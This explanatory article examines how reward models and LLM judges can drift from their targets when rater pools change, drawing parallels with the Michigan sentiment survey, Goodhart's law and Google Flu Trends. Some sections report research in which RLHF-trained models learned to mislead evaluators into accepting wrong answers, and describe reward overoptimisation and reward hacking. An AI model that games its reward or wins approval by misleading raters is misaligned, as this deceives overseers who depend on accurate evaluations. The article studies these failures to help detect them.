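# Detecting when reward models and LLM judges stop tracking their target after the raters change

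## What approval proxies measure and what they are meant to track

An approval proxy is any score that stands in for human approval of an AI system's output. It may be people's raw ratings, a reward model's score, or a grade from an LLM judge. Developers train a reward model on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people will prefer. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade outputs in place of a person. Developers use these scores to train language models, choose between versions, and decide whether a version is good enough to release.

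Approval is itself a proxy for what the developer wants the score to track, called the target. For medical answers the target might be correctness, and for a tutoring product it might be how much students learn. The raters, who score or compare outputs, change when a company switches labelling vendors, a crowdwork platform recruits in new countries, or a product attracts a new group of users. The relation between score and target can change with them. This can happen without any software failure, and the usual quality statistics may not change.

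### Ratings, comparisons and reward models

The simplest rating is a number. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors grade the overall quality of responses from 1 to 7 when evaluating InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. For training, developers mostly ask raters to compare responses instead. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and that comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

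The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such pairs into scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The margin is $r_A - r_B$. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives about 73%, and a margin of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

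The formula uses only the margins between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves each predicted preference unchanged, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstration answers averaged 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns for this reason against reading a raw reward score as an absolute amount of utility. A rule such as "release if the mean score exceeds 2" treats the score this way.

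The formula also has no term for the annotator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the model's assumptions, and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, interpret the left-hand side as the share of a defined population of annotators who prefer A to B. Given unlimited comparisons and a freely adjustable score for each response, a Bradley-Terry reward model then ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random member of the population prefers the response to a random alternative. Borda's method is a voting rule, so a rater pool (the people whose ratings count in a given period) is in that sense an electorate, and its membership helps determine the ranking.

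*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. The fitted margin is the logarithm of 0.6/0.4, about 0.41 in favour of directness. If a new pool has the opposite split, the margin becomes −0.41, although no individual has changed their mind.

### Who the raters are

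Much of what the technical literature calls human preference came from small groups of paid people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, through the freelance platform Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Other developers buy ratings from crowdworkers, whom they know less well. Ratings also come from ordinary users who choose to take part, as on the public website Chatbot Arena, where visitors type their own prompts and vote for one of two models' outputs.

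Other people besides the raters influence what an approval proxy measures. Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues include the researchers who wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases, and the customers whose prompts supplied the tasks. An LLM judge has no raters of its own, but people influence it through the labels that developers use to write, test and calibrate its instructions.

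Raters often disagree. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second, unscreened group from the same vendors agreed 77.3% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier study of the same technique, reported 73% agreement between labellers on evaluation comparisons. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. A reward model that matches individual raters about 73% of the time does roughly as well as another rater would, so a developer could reasonably regard it as finished.

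### The two links

A reward score has to match the raters' approval, and that approval has to track what the developer wants. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities: what the developer wants, such as correctness; what human evaluators approve; and the trained or automatic reward that imitates those evaluators. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to score highly on such a reward.

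Wen and colleagues measured both approval and correctness on tasks whose answers they could check. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators from Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. After RLHF, evaluators approved the outputs more often, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the question task and by 14.3 points in programming, but correctness barely changed. In one version of the question task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after.

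The programming task also shows that the reward tracked evaluators' verdicts better than those verdicts tracked correctness. A pilot had shown that evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 at which evaluators correlated with one another. Actual correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. The models were small and the evaluators hurried, so the figures may not carry over to present systems, but those systems still use a proxy to track raters' judgments and rely on those judgments to track the truth.

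Evidence on the second link is easier to collect because it requires only more ratings. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted preferences with 72.4% accuracy for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for the others. This suggests that a reward model trained on part of a team carries over fairly well to the rest, but it doesn't test the first link. Ziegler and colleagues had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers who trained it. Their summarisation model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy.

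### What happens when the pool changes

Take a company whose target is correctness and which replaces its labelling vendor.

If the reward model is frozen when the raters change, the same output keeps the same score, and the relation between score and correctness stays the same. The score becomes a worse predictor of current raters' judgments, because the model still predicts those of the old raters. Agreement with current raters might fall by the three points that Ouyang and colleagues saw within one team, or by much more if the old and new pools have less in common. An alarm on agreement would then go off even though the score is as good a guide to correctness as before. Raw ratings come from the new raters immediately, so any dashboard built on them can jump in the week of the change.

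Suppose the company retrains on the new pool's comparisons. Retraining repairs the second link but passes on any fault in the first. In an invented example, each of 1,000 pairs has one correct and one incorrect response, and the correct response is also the better written in 800 of them. The old raters check facts, and on every pair 73% of them choose the correct response. The new raters have less time, and on every pair 73% of them choose the better-written one. A reward model that learns the majority choice agrees with a random rater 73% of the time both before and after the change. But it used to pick the correct response in all 1,000 pairs, and now it does so in only 800. No statistic that compares the model only with its current raters can detect this loss, because the model's choices changed along with the raters' choices.

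Many companies would train on old and new comparisons together, so the model would fit the average. If equal numbers of comparisons come from the 60/40 pool and a 40/60 pool, the margin between direct and cautious answers is zero, even though neither pool was indifferent between them.

Collecting more labels does not correct a lasting shift in how raters judge. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain that influences on raters average out as the dataset grows if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, while a persistent shift in one direction remains and enters the reward model. The paper is about raters working under stress, and it proposes a hypothesis and a way to audit it but reports no measured effect. The algebra, though, applies to any lasting shift, including one caused by hiring different raters.

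For an LLM judge, leaving the instructions unchanged corresponds to freezing a reward model, and tuning them until the judge's verdicts match the new raters' labels corresponds to retraining one.

### Choosing the target

Assuming that the target is correctness was convenient because, where an answer key or a set of unit tests exists, the target doesn't change with the raters. Few requests can be checked this way. Of the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's early models, Ouyang and colleagues counted about 18% as classification or question answering and about 57% as open-ended generation or brainstorming.

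Another possible target is a later outcome. *RLHS* (2025) compared a model trained on immediate feedback with one trained on feedback that raters gave after seeing some of the consequences. Users were slightly more satisfied with the first model when they used it (3.74), but their satisfaction fell sharply once they learned how things had turned out. Satisfaction with the second model showed no reliable decline and was 3.71 in hindsight. Such outcomes are more informative than first impressions, but they arrive late, and for many tasks nobody records them.

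Some developers will prefer to measure the target by the judgement of a reference panel, a small and carefully recruited group. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used its own researchers in roughly this way. On one shared set of comparisons, single labellers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority verdict of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. A panel's verdict evidently depends on how it deliberates, so a developer who wants a stable target has to keep the panel's procedure constant as well as its membership.

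The remaining candidate is the preferences of a population, such as everyone who uses the product. The raters are then a sample of the target. If the vendor has only changed how it samples the same population, the measurement has changed but the target has not. But if the product has launched in Brazil and a third of its users are now Brazilian, the target itself has changed, and a reward model that follows the new ratings is working correctly. The ratings could look identical in both cases. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on whose preferences the developer meant to serve, so that has to be decided before anyone can define a null hypothesis for a test that detects a break.

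Statistical methods cannot determine which standard an LLM judge should be calibrated against. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which presents a calibration method for such judges, calls that choice "a governance question" and leaves it outside the method. Even after naming the population, a developer still has to choose how to combine its members' preferences. Halpern and colleagues point out that many pipelines reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before training. This replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests a response wins. The average strength of preference is harder to recover. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that comparisons without information about the annotators are not enough to identify the response with the highest average reward across different types of user. A comparison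 records which answer someone chose but not how strongly they preferred it, so populations with quite different averages can produce nearly the same data.

### A definition of a break

With a target in hand, the relation can be written down. Let $S$ be the approval proxy and $Y$ the measured target for the same outputs:

$$Y = a + bS + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an error that averages zero. A break is a lasting change in $a$ or $b$ that happens suddenly or within a short period, as has happened to several economic indicators. A gradual change in the same relation is drift.

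A change in $a$ makes absolute thresholds unreliable. Suppose $S$ is a system's mean rating out of 100, $Y$ is the percentage of its answers that are correct, and with the old pool of raters $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The company releases any system that scores at least 80. A more lenient pool then rates the same answers 8 points higher, so $a$ becomes −8, and a system that scores 80 now gets 72% of its answers right. The ranking of the systems stays the same. Raters differ in severity, the tendency to score lower than others on the same items, and $a$ changes with the pool's average severity. This can happen when new raters join or when existing raters raise their standards.

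Even one careful person can produce such a jump. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical antithesis in research papers, had two annotators mark items as annoying or not. One of them marked 5.6% of recent items as annoying in a first batch and 10.0% in a second, labelled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch. Because items came in random order, the shift raised the rate for every category alike and distorted comparisons between categories much less than the overall level.

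A change in $b$ weakens or reverses rankings. This example keeps the spread of the scores the same and assumes that each system's true value scatters around the line independently and normally, with a standard deviation of 10 points. At $b = 1$, a system that scores 10 points above another has a 76% probability of being better. The probability falls to 58% at $b = 0.3$ and to 42% at $b = -0.3$, where the company would do better choosing at random.

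$b$ can halve merely because the new raters use twice as much of the scale. In that case the rankings are as good as before, and only the sizes of the gaps between scores are misleading. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted a line of this form to each of 1,394 participants in PRISM, a public preference dataset, to predict their ratings from a shared reward model. Giving each person a slope and an offset cut the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. The share of pairs in the right order was 68.34% with or without the correction, because a line with a positive slope cannot change the order. Pairwise accuracy therefore doesn't detect changes in $a$ or any simple stretching of the scale.

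The other is that $a$ must change equally for every system to preserve the rankings. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated an LLM judge against a stronger model's verdicts, then checked the calibration on several systems. It held for most of them but overstated the quality of one that was deliberately unhelpful. An error that affects only one system can rank it above a better one.

For a reward model, $a$ has no fixed meaning until someone sets the zero point, and every retraining can move that point. Developers who only compare outputs can avoid the problem by working with margins. Subtracting one output's equation from another's removes $a$ and leaves $Y_A - Y_B = b(S_A - S_B)$ plus error.

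### Overoptimisation

The score can also diverge from the target when the raters have not changed. In overoptimisation, the policy (the language model being trained) changes instead. Training pushes it towards outputs with high scores, and past a certain point, more and more of these are outputs that the reward model scores incorrectly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurement. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, other reward models learned from its labels, and Gao and colleagues then optimised against those proxies and looked up the gold score of the results. They measured the distance the policy had travelled by its KL divergence from the starting point, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions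 differ, and wrote $d$ for the square root. When they drew many responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depending on the proxy. It climbs, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls while the proxy score goes on rising. The gold model never changes, so the experiment excludes any effect of new raters by design.

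Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data as a variable, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Letting the policy move much further than $\log M$ gains nothing and risks a decline. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the flattening is better established than the exact curve. Aouad and colleagues have not yet repeated the test with human raters.

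A proxy reward can rise while accuracy falls, even early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a model for legal reasoning, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between training steps 15 and 45 of 476, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%.

Overoptimisation may also shrink $b$ if the equation for a break is fitted to the policy's current outputs. Outputs from before the training run can be used to distinguish the two failures. After overoptimisation, these outputs keep their scores, and the scores predict the target as well as before. After a change of raters, the same outputs receive different ratings, and a reward model retrained on the new pool also scores them differently. The definition of a break therefore assumes a fixed set of outputs.

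Both failures can occur together, and the usual remedy for one can make the other more likely. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels on the policy's latest summaries and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. On one of their two datasets, labellers preferred this policy's summaries 71% of the time over those of a policy whose reward model had learned only from the original model's outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that such retraining slows overoptimisation but helps less each round. Each round also needs new ratings, and the raters may change between the first round and the last.

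## How earlier indicators stopped working

Economists and epidemiologists relied on proxies long before AI developers did, and several well-known proxies stopped tracking their targets. The closest parallel to a change of raters comes from the University of Michigan's consumer survey, which has asked American households about their finances and the economy since 1946. The university condenses the answers into an index of consumer sentiment, which forecasters use as an early guide to consumer spending because official spending figures arrive later. In 2024 the university changed how it found respondents and how they submitted their answers, and economists still disagree about how this affected the index.

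### The Michigan survey moves to the web

The survey's staff used to interview people by calling random mobile numbers. By 2024, each completed interview took more than 90 dialled numbers and over three hours of an interviewer's time, according to the survey's director, Hsu (2024), in *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release*. The staff switched to posting invitations to a sample of addresses and having people answer on a website. Web interviews made up a quarter of the sample in April 2024, half in May, three quarters in June and all of it from July.

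The switch from phone to web let people without a mobile phone take part but excluded people without internet access. According to Ricottone's *Surveys of Consumers Technical Report*, a set of notes on the university's documentation, the web survey also asks for the adult who owns or rents the home, which the phone survey did not. People now answered on a screen instead of speaking to an interviewer. Earlier research had found that people give more favourable answers to a friendly interviewer and may choose middle options such as "same" more often on a screen.

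In May 2024, within weeks of the change, the preliminary index fell from 77.2 to 67.4. The same day, *Phased Transition To U.Mich Survey Collection Should Minimize Impact*, from the market news service MNI, reported speculation that the new method might be responsible. The quarterly averages in the University of Michigan's *The Index of Consumer Sentiment* fell from 78.4 in the first quarter to 68.1 in the third. However, a real decline in consumer sentiment would have lowered the index in the same way.

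In October 2024, Ryan Cummings and Ernie Tedeschi, economists at Stanford and Yale, estimated how much the switch from phone to online interviews had changed the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index. During the changeover, the university interviewed some people by phone and others online in the same months, and it released the individual responses. Cummings and Tedeschi regressed each person's score on whether they had answered online, controlling for demographic differences. They put the effect at 8.9 points, or more than 11% of the index, as quoted in Econbrowser's *Why So Glum?* (2024). Ricottone's *The effect of online interviews on the University of Michigan Survey* gives the standard error as 2.39, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 14 points. The university's own analysis found an effect of 6.6 points, according to Axios' *Why one measure of consumer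 sentiment looks lower than the others* (2024).

Almost all of the effect was in people's view of current conditions, which scored 18.7 points lower online. The difference in expectations was 2.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Online respondents also left more answers blank, which Cummings and Tedeschi took as a sign that they were less engaged.

As a check, the adjusted Michigan series was compared with one from Morning Consult, a polling company that asks the same questions and had been online throughout. The two closely resembled each other. Econbrowser then tested for breaks in the relation between sentiment and a few economic variables. The official series showed instability around 2020, 2023 and 2024. After the adjustment, the 2024 break disappeared, but the two earlier ones remained. The change of method possibly explained less than half of the gap between sentiment and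 what the economic data would have predicted.

Cummings and Tedeschi proposed adding the missing points back. The University of Michigan has made a similar correction since the early 1970s, adding a constant to the index to allow for a change in sample design in the 1950s, but it declined to make this one. Its *U-M consumer sentiment surveys remain robust measurement of economic behavior* (2024) explains that the size of the effect differs between questions and that no single model would suit every user. Two versions of the index have circulated since. When the index rose to 55.7 in early December 2026, Reuters' *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December* (2026) gave the official series, while Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026) charted it with the Cummings-Tedeschi adjustment and still found sentiment low.

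The gradual changeover made the drop possible to measure but harder to notice. Outsiders could run the regression only because both methods were in use for three months. But the changeover also spread the drop over four monthly changes of about 2 points each, which ordinary movements in the index can easily hide. Hsu wanted this smoothing to spare users a sharp break. A company that moves a quarter of its ratings at a time to a new vendor will get the same smooth curve, and it can recover the size of the jump only if it has recorded which vendor supplied each rating.

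### How a 0.97 correlation can hide a gap

Michigan had also run a small monthly web survey alongside the official phone survey since 2017. The two versions of the index had a correlation of 0.97 over those seven years, which the university cites as evidence that both capture the same information.

A correlation ignores level and scale because its calculation subtracts each series' average and divides by its standard deviation. If every web reading were exactly 9 points below the phone reading for the same month, the correlation would be 1. In the equation for a break, a high correlation is compatible with any $a$ and any positive $b$. Of Michigan's three headline indices, the one for current conditions had the highest correlation between phone and web, at 0.98, but it is also where Cummings and Tedeschi found the gap of almost 19 points.

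The figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because sentiment moved so much in those years. The official quarterly averages ranged from 98.9 to 56.1, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. With that much spread, a correlation of 0.97 still leaves a typical scatter around the best-fitting line of

$$15 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.97^2} \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

In a calmer period, with a standard deviation of 5, the same scatter would give a correlation of about 0.68. Similarly, two rater pools can agree very well on a test set ranging from terrible to excellent answers, but much less well on the outputs of two recent model versions, which is usually the comparison the developer cares about.

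For the Michigan question about expected income, even the correlation was low, at 0.14. The share of respondents who expected their income to stay the same ranged from 22% to 29% by phone and from 18% to 62% on the web. No constant can correct for the gap because it kept changing, and Hsu told users to interpret the question separately before and after the switch.

The parallel survey became useful again in May 2026, when the index fell to a record low of 44.8 and some users suspected that the web method was the cause. The previous low, in June 2022, was 50.0 by phone. *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship* (Hsu, 2026) pointed out that the experimental web survey had given 46.3 that month. May 2026 was therefore a record low by either method, but the drop was 1.5 points when web results were compared with each other, rather than 5.2. Sampling error could account for a 1.5-point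 difference, because the web samples before 2024 were much smaller than the official ones.

Hsu's figures for June 2022 also suggest that the gap varied by party affiliation. Phone readings exceeded web readings by 1.7 points among Republicans, 3.6 among Democrats and 7.8 among independents. These are small samples from a single month, but if the pattern is real, the right correction depends on who is in the sample.

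The new sample is more representative than the old one in its balance of Democratic and Republican counties. Almost half of Americans live in counties that consistently vote Democratic and about 40% in counties that consistently vote Republican, a difference of 8 to 10 percentage points. The difference averaged 22 points in the old mobile-phone samples and is below 10 in the new web samples. So a series can jump because its sample has become more representative. A company that replaces a convenient group of raters with a careful sample of its users should expect a jump too.

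### The weaker link with spending

Even if the index still measures households' mood in the same way, mood may no longer predict spending, just as raters' approval can be measured accurately and still be a poor guide to correctness. Brave, Henken and Jolley, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, examined this in *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending with a New Composite Index* (2026). They correlated the index with annual growth in real consumer spending over rolling ten-year windows. The correlation averaged 0.69 before 2020 and is now close to zero.

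The correlation fell sharply in 2020, four years before Michigan switched to a web survey, and had been declining before that, so the switch cannot be the main reason. The correlation for a rival index from the Conference Board, a business research group, also fell, from an average of 0.60 to about 0.35. The Chicago Fed cites earlier work by Brave and Herbstman, who found that after 2020 Michigan's respondents became less optimistic on average, and that their sentiment responded less to unemployment and more to income growth. Michigan was still interviewing by phone at the time, so people seem to have changed how they judge the economy.

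A commenter on Econbrowser's post about the paper (2026) offered another possible explanation, arguing that richer households now account for most of the growth in spending. If so, an index that counts every household equally could diverge from total spending even if everyone answered as before. The commenter also objected that adjusting the index until it fits spending again removes the discrepancy without explaining it.

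Brave, Henken and Jolley combined the Michigan index with the Conference Board's and with four daily measures, two from surveys, one from news and one from social media, to find out how much of the problem is specific to Michigan. Their model lets the intercept for Michigan change over time, and it estimated a break in early 2024 even though they had not given it the date when the survey moved to the web. The estimated error was nearly zero for several months before the switch and about 10 points just after it, and has since grown to between 25 and 30 points.

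This growth is still disputed. The 2024 overlap showed a web effect of 7 to 9 points, at most about a third of the present estimate. Something else must explain the rest, and it may not be a fault in Michigan's survey. Morning Consult's data account for 93% of the variation in the composite index, so the "error" is largely the difference between Michigan's survey and Morning Consult's, and treating it as Michigan's error assumes that Morning Consult's survey stayed accurate. *Why Michigan Is Wrong* (Leer, 2026), by Morning Consult's chief economist, puts the gap at 22 points in January 2026, but Morning Consult sells a competing product. The other daily measures also diverged from Michigan's at about the same time, which supports the Chicago Fed's position.

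The Chicago Fed doubts that online interviewing alone is the cause, since nearly all its comparison series use online data too. It suggests that the survey method interacts with the topics covered. A change in respondents' political mix seems an unlikely cause, because Hsu shows that the share of Republicans stayed within its historical range until March 2025, well after the switch and soon after a new president took office. Party affiliation is also an unreliable basis for reweighting a sample, because about one in five people name a different one when surveyed again six or twelve months later.

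Michigan's 0.97 can't settle the matter because it describes the years before the gap is supposed to have grown. Now that the phone interviews have ended, nobody can measure the current difference between phone and web. A useful test would compare Michigan's experimental web series with Morning Consult's from 2018 onwards, since neither changed its method in 2024. If those two also diverged after the switch, the web format alone could not be the cause.

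The forecasting evidence is also inconclusive. In simulated forecasts of spending, the composite index generally did better than Michigan's, but for most of the period both did worse than a model with no sentiment measure. The composite has beaten that model only since late 2025. Removing the estimated bias may have corrected the measure of mood without restoring much of its earlier ability to predict spending.

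### Monetary targets

Central banks have tried to control an indicator directly, which nobody was doing with the Michigan index. In the early 1970s many of them set targets for the growth of the money supply to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, depending on which deposits are included, and each country tended to choose the measure that had been most stably related to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked at a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an encyclopedia entry on *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation.

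The entry attributes the pattern mainly to incentives. People and firms change their behaviour to meet a target, and the authorities may look away so they can claim success. Selection could produce some of the same pattern without any change in behaviour. If a central bank picks the most stable of several noisy relations, that relation will probably look less stable in later data. Similarly, a developer who tries 20 sets of instructions for an LLM judge and keeps the one that best matched last month's labels should expect it to match later labels less well. The oil shock of 1973–74 also disrupted the economy, and Goodhart's observation does not separate these causes.

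The US Federal Reserve began to target money growth directly in October 1979, especially growth in M1, which consists mainly of cash and checking accounts. For three decades, spending per dollar of M1 had risen by about 3% a year. That trend broke after deregulation made interest-bearing checking accounts legal nationwide in 1981, because people moved savings into them and M1 came to include those savings. Officials could see the break in the national accounts within a few quarters, and they played down the M1 target from October 1982.

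The theoretical argument came from Robert Lucas in 1976. The equations in an economic model summarise people's decisions, and those decisions depend on what people expect. A new policy changes expectations, so it also changes the equations. Among the examples that Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, works through is the relation between inflation and output. Each producer sees the price in its own market and cannot tell at once whether that price has risen relative to others or whether all prices are rising. Output then follows

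$$y_t = y^* + b\,(p_t - p_{t-1} - \pi)$$

where $y^*$ is normal output, $p_t - p_{t-1}$ is actual inflation and $\pi$ is the inflation that producers expect. As long as $\pi$ is constant, an economist who plots output against inflation finds a stable line with slope $b$ and intercept $y^* - b\pi$. It looks as if one more point of inflation buys $b$ more output.

Suppose the government acts on this and permanently raises inflation by one point. Once producers expect it, $\pi$ also rises by one point, the two changes cancel, and output returns to normal. The intercept of the fitted line has then fallen by $b$. The slope can change too. If the general price level becomes more volatile, a price rise in a producer's own market is weaker evidence that its product is worth more, so producers respond less. Both coefficients in the equation for a break can therefore shift even though the statisticians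 collect the same data from the same firms.

Lucas accepted that econometric models were good at short-term forecasting. Forecasters had learned to adjust the intercept whenever their predictions missed in the same direction several times in a row.

### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008 Google began using search queries to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The official count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took one to two weeks longer. Ginsberg and colleagues had compared 50 million common queries with past CDC figures and kept 45 of them (*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, 2009). On held-out data, the estimates' correlation with the official count averaged 0.97.

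Google Flu Trends first failed within months of its launch, when it underestimated the swine flu outbreak of spring 2009, which arrived outside the normal season. Google revised the model that autumn. In a better-known failure, its estimated peak for the winter of 2012–13 was about twice the official one. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) showed in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The official figures came out every week, so counting how often the estimates were too high would have exposed the problem more than a year before the press did.

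Lazer and colleagues gave two main reasons. The original model drew on a pool of 50 million queries, and many searches rise and fall with the seasons, so it had partly learned to detect winter. Google had also kept changing its search page, for example by suggesting related terms, which altered what people searched for. Heavy press coverage of flu probably led healthy people to search as well. Google updated the model again in 2013 and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

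### The Leading Economic Index

The Conference Board publishes the Leading Economic Index, which combines ten series such as factory orders, building permits, share prices and interest rates. Analysts watch it because it has tended to fall before recessions. It started falling in early 2022, and by that summer the Conference Board was forecasting a recession. No recession came in 2022, 2023 or 2024, and output grew by well over 2% in 2023. The Conference Board stopped treating the index as a recession signal in February 2024.

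The usual explanation is that the economy had changed in ways the index did not cover. The index gives a lot of weight to manufacturing and interest rates, while households had savings left over from the pandemic and kept spending on services. This account is plausible, but analysts put most of it together after the forecast had failed. The long delay is easier to explain, because a forecaster can postpone a predicted recession from one quarter to the next without admitting an error, whereas a flu estimate is proved right or wrong within two weeks. One of the index's ten series also draws on the Michigan survey's expectations questions, so some of the survey's unexplained gloom fed into the index.

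### Which failures resemble a change of raters

Strictly, a change of raters is a change in the people who answer, and none of these cases is a clean example. Michigan's comes closest, but Cummings and Tedeschi still found a gap of 8.9 points between phone and web respondents after controlling for demographic differences. Either the two groups differed in ways the survey did not record, or the same people would have answered differently on a screen. The Conference Board's experience favours the second explanation. It moved its consumer survey from post to web in 2021, and the Chicago Fed reports only a fairly small effect. That fits Hsu's view that the friendly phone interviewer is the likely cause of Michigan's gap, since neither a postal form nor a website has an interviewer.

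If she is right, the change at Michigan was mostly a change of measuring instrument, and so was Google's redesign of its search page. For approval ratings, the equivalent is a new rating screen, rewritten instructions or an update to the model behind an LLM judge. A switch of vendor often brings a new screen and new people in the same week, and anyone comparing ratings before and after will attribute the effects of both to the new people.

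The money-supply targets failed at least partly because using the indicator changed people's behaviour. The counterpart in AI training is overoptimisation, where the policy moves towards whatever the reward model overrates. Raters can change their behaviour too. If a vendor starts paying them for agreeing with the majority, they have a reason to guess what others will choose, and agreement will rise whether or not their judgments improve.

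A change in the economy was enough to make the Leading Economic Index stop working, even without a change in the index itself or in anyone's incentives. An approval proxy fails the same way when users start to ask for different work. Raters who could judge a short factual answer may be unable to judge a 2,000-line program, and replacing them with equally skilled people would not help.

### Where the comparison fails

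In most of these cases, somebody eventually measured the target. Spending figures come out every month, the CDC counted flu cases every week, and a committee of economists dates recessions, though often about a year late. Lucas's forecasters could correct their intercepts only because they soon learned how wrong they had been. People who rely on approval ratings often never learn how wrong they were. If a chatbot gives someone plausible but bad advice about a lease and gets a thumbs-up, probably nobody will later record the mistake.

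The dispute over Michigan's gap is the most relevant part of this history. Nobody can observe the public mood directly, so economists can only compare one survey with another. They had seven years of parallel data, public individual responses and a competitor asking identical questions. More than two years after the switch, they still disagree about whether the index is off by 7 points or by 30. A company that changes labelling vendors over a weekend has much less evidence for judging how the change affected its labels.

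A lab that changes its raters can have the new raters score the same outputs the old raters scored, because those outputs still exist word for word. Economists who run surveys don't have this advantage. The University of Michigan, for example, can't go back and interview the households of June 2022 on the web for its consumer survey if it didn't do so then.

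## How rater pools change in practice

Having new raters score old outputs works best when a team knows when its rater pool changed, so it helps to log the date and size of every event that might have changed the pool. Each date is then a candidate break date. Academic researchers have documented many such events on crowdwork platforms because they buy survey answers there. Changes at labelling vendors are known mostly from press reports.

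### Crowdwork platforms

In the summer of 2018, researchers using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, noticed a sudden rise in inconsistent and even random answers. Many came from a few locations, so some researchers suspected bots. TurkPrime, which sells tools for running studies on the platform, traced about 60 of these locations to server farms, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *These Aren't the Bots You're Looking For*. Moss and Litman, in *After the Bot Scare*, blamed foreign workers who used the servers to hide their location, and reported good data after blocking them with TurkPrime's own tools. Academics who analysed IP addresses also found people faking their location, many of them in Venezuela (*How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research*, The Monkey Cage, 2018).

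The start date is uncertain. Moss and Litman date the worries to early August, but *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) examined 38 studies and found that location fraud was not new but had recently increased. A team with ratings from that year should probably treat several months as suspect rather than test for a change on a single day.

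Across three surveys between 2018 and 2020, joking or insincere answers more than tripled. A team that monitored only IP addresses would have recorded an improvement, because the number of addresses used to get around location rules or complete a survey more than once fell by almost half.

The change at Prolific, a rival platform aimed at academic researchers, was faster and easier to date. On 24 July 2021, a TikTok video recommending the site as a side job went viral. About 30,000 people signed up, mostly women in their twenties, according to *We recently went viral on TikTok* (Charalambides, 2021). Women had given about half of the platform's responses before the video and made up 75% of survey takers at the peak, according to i-D's *How one teen's TikTok created a crisis for the paid survey industry*.

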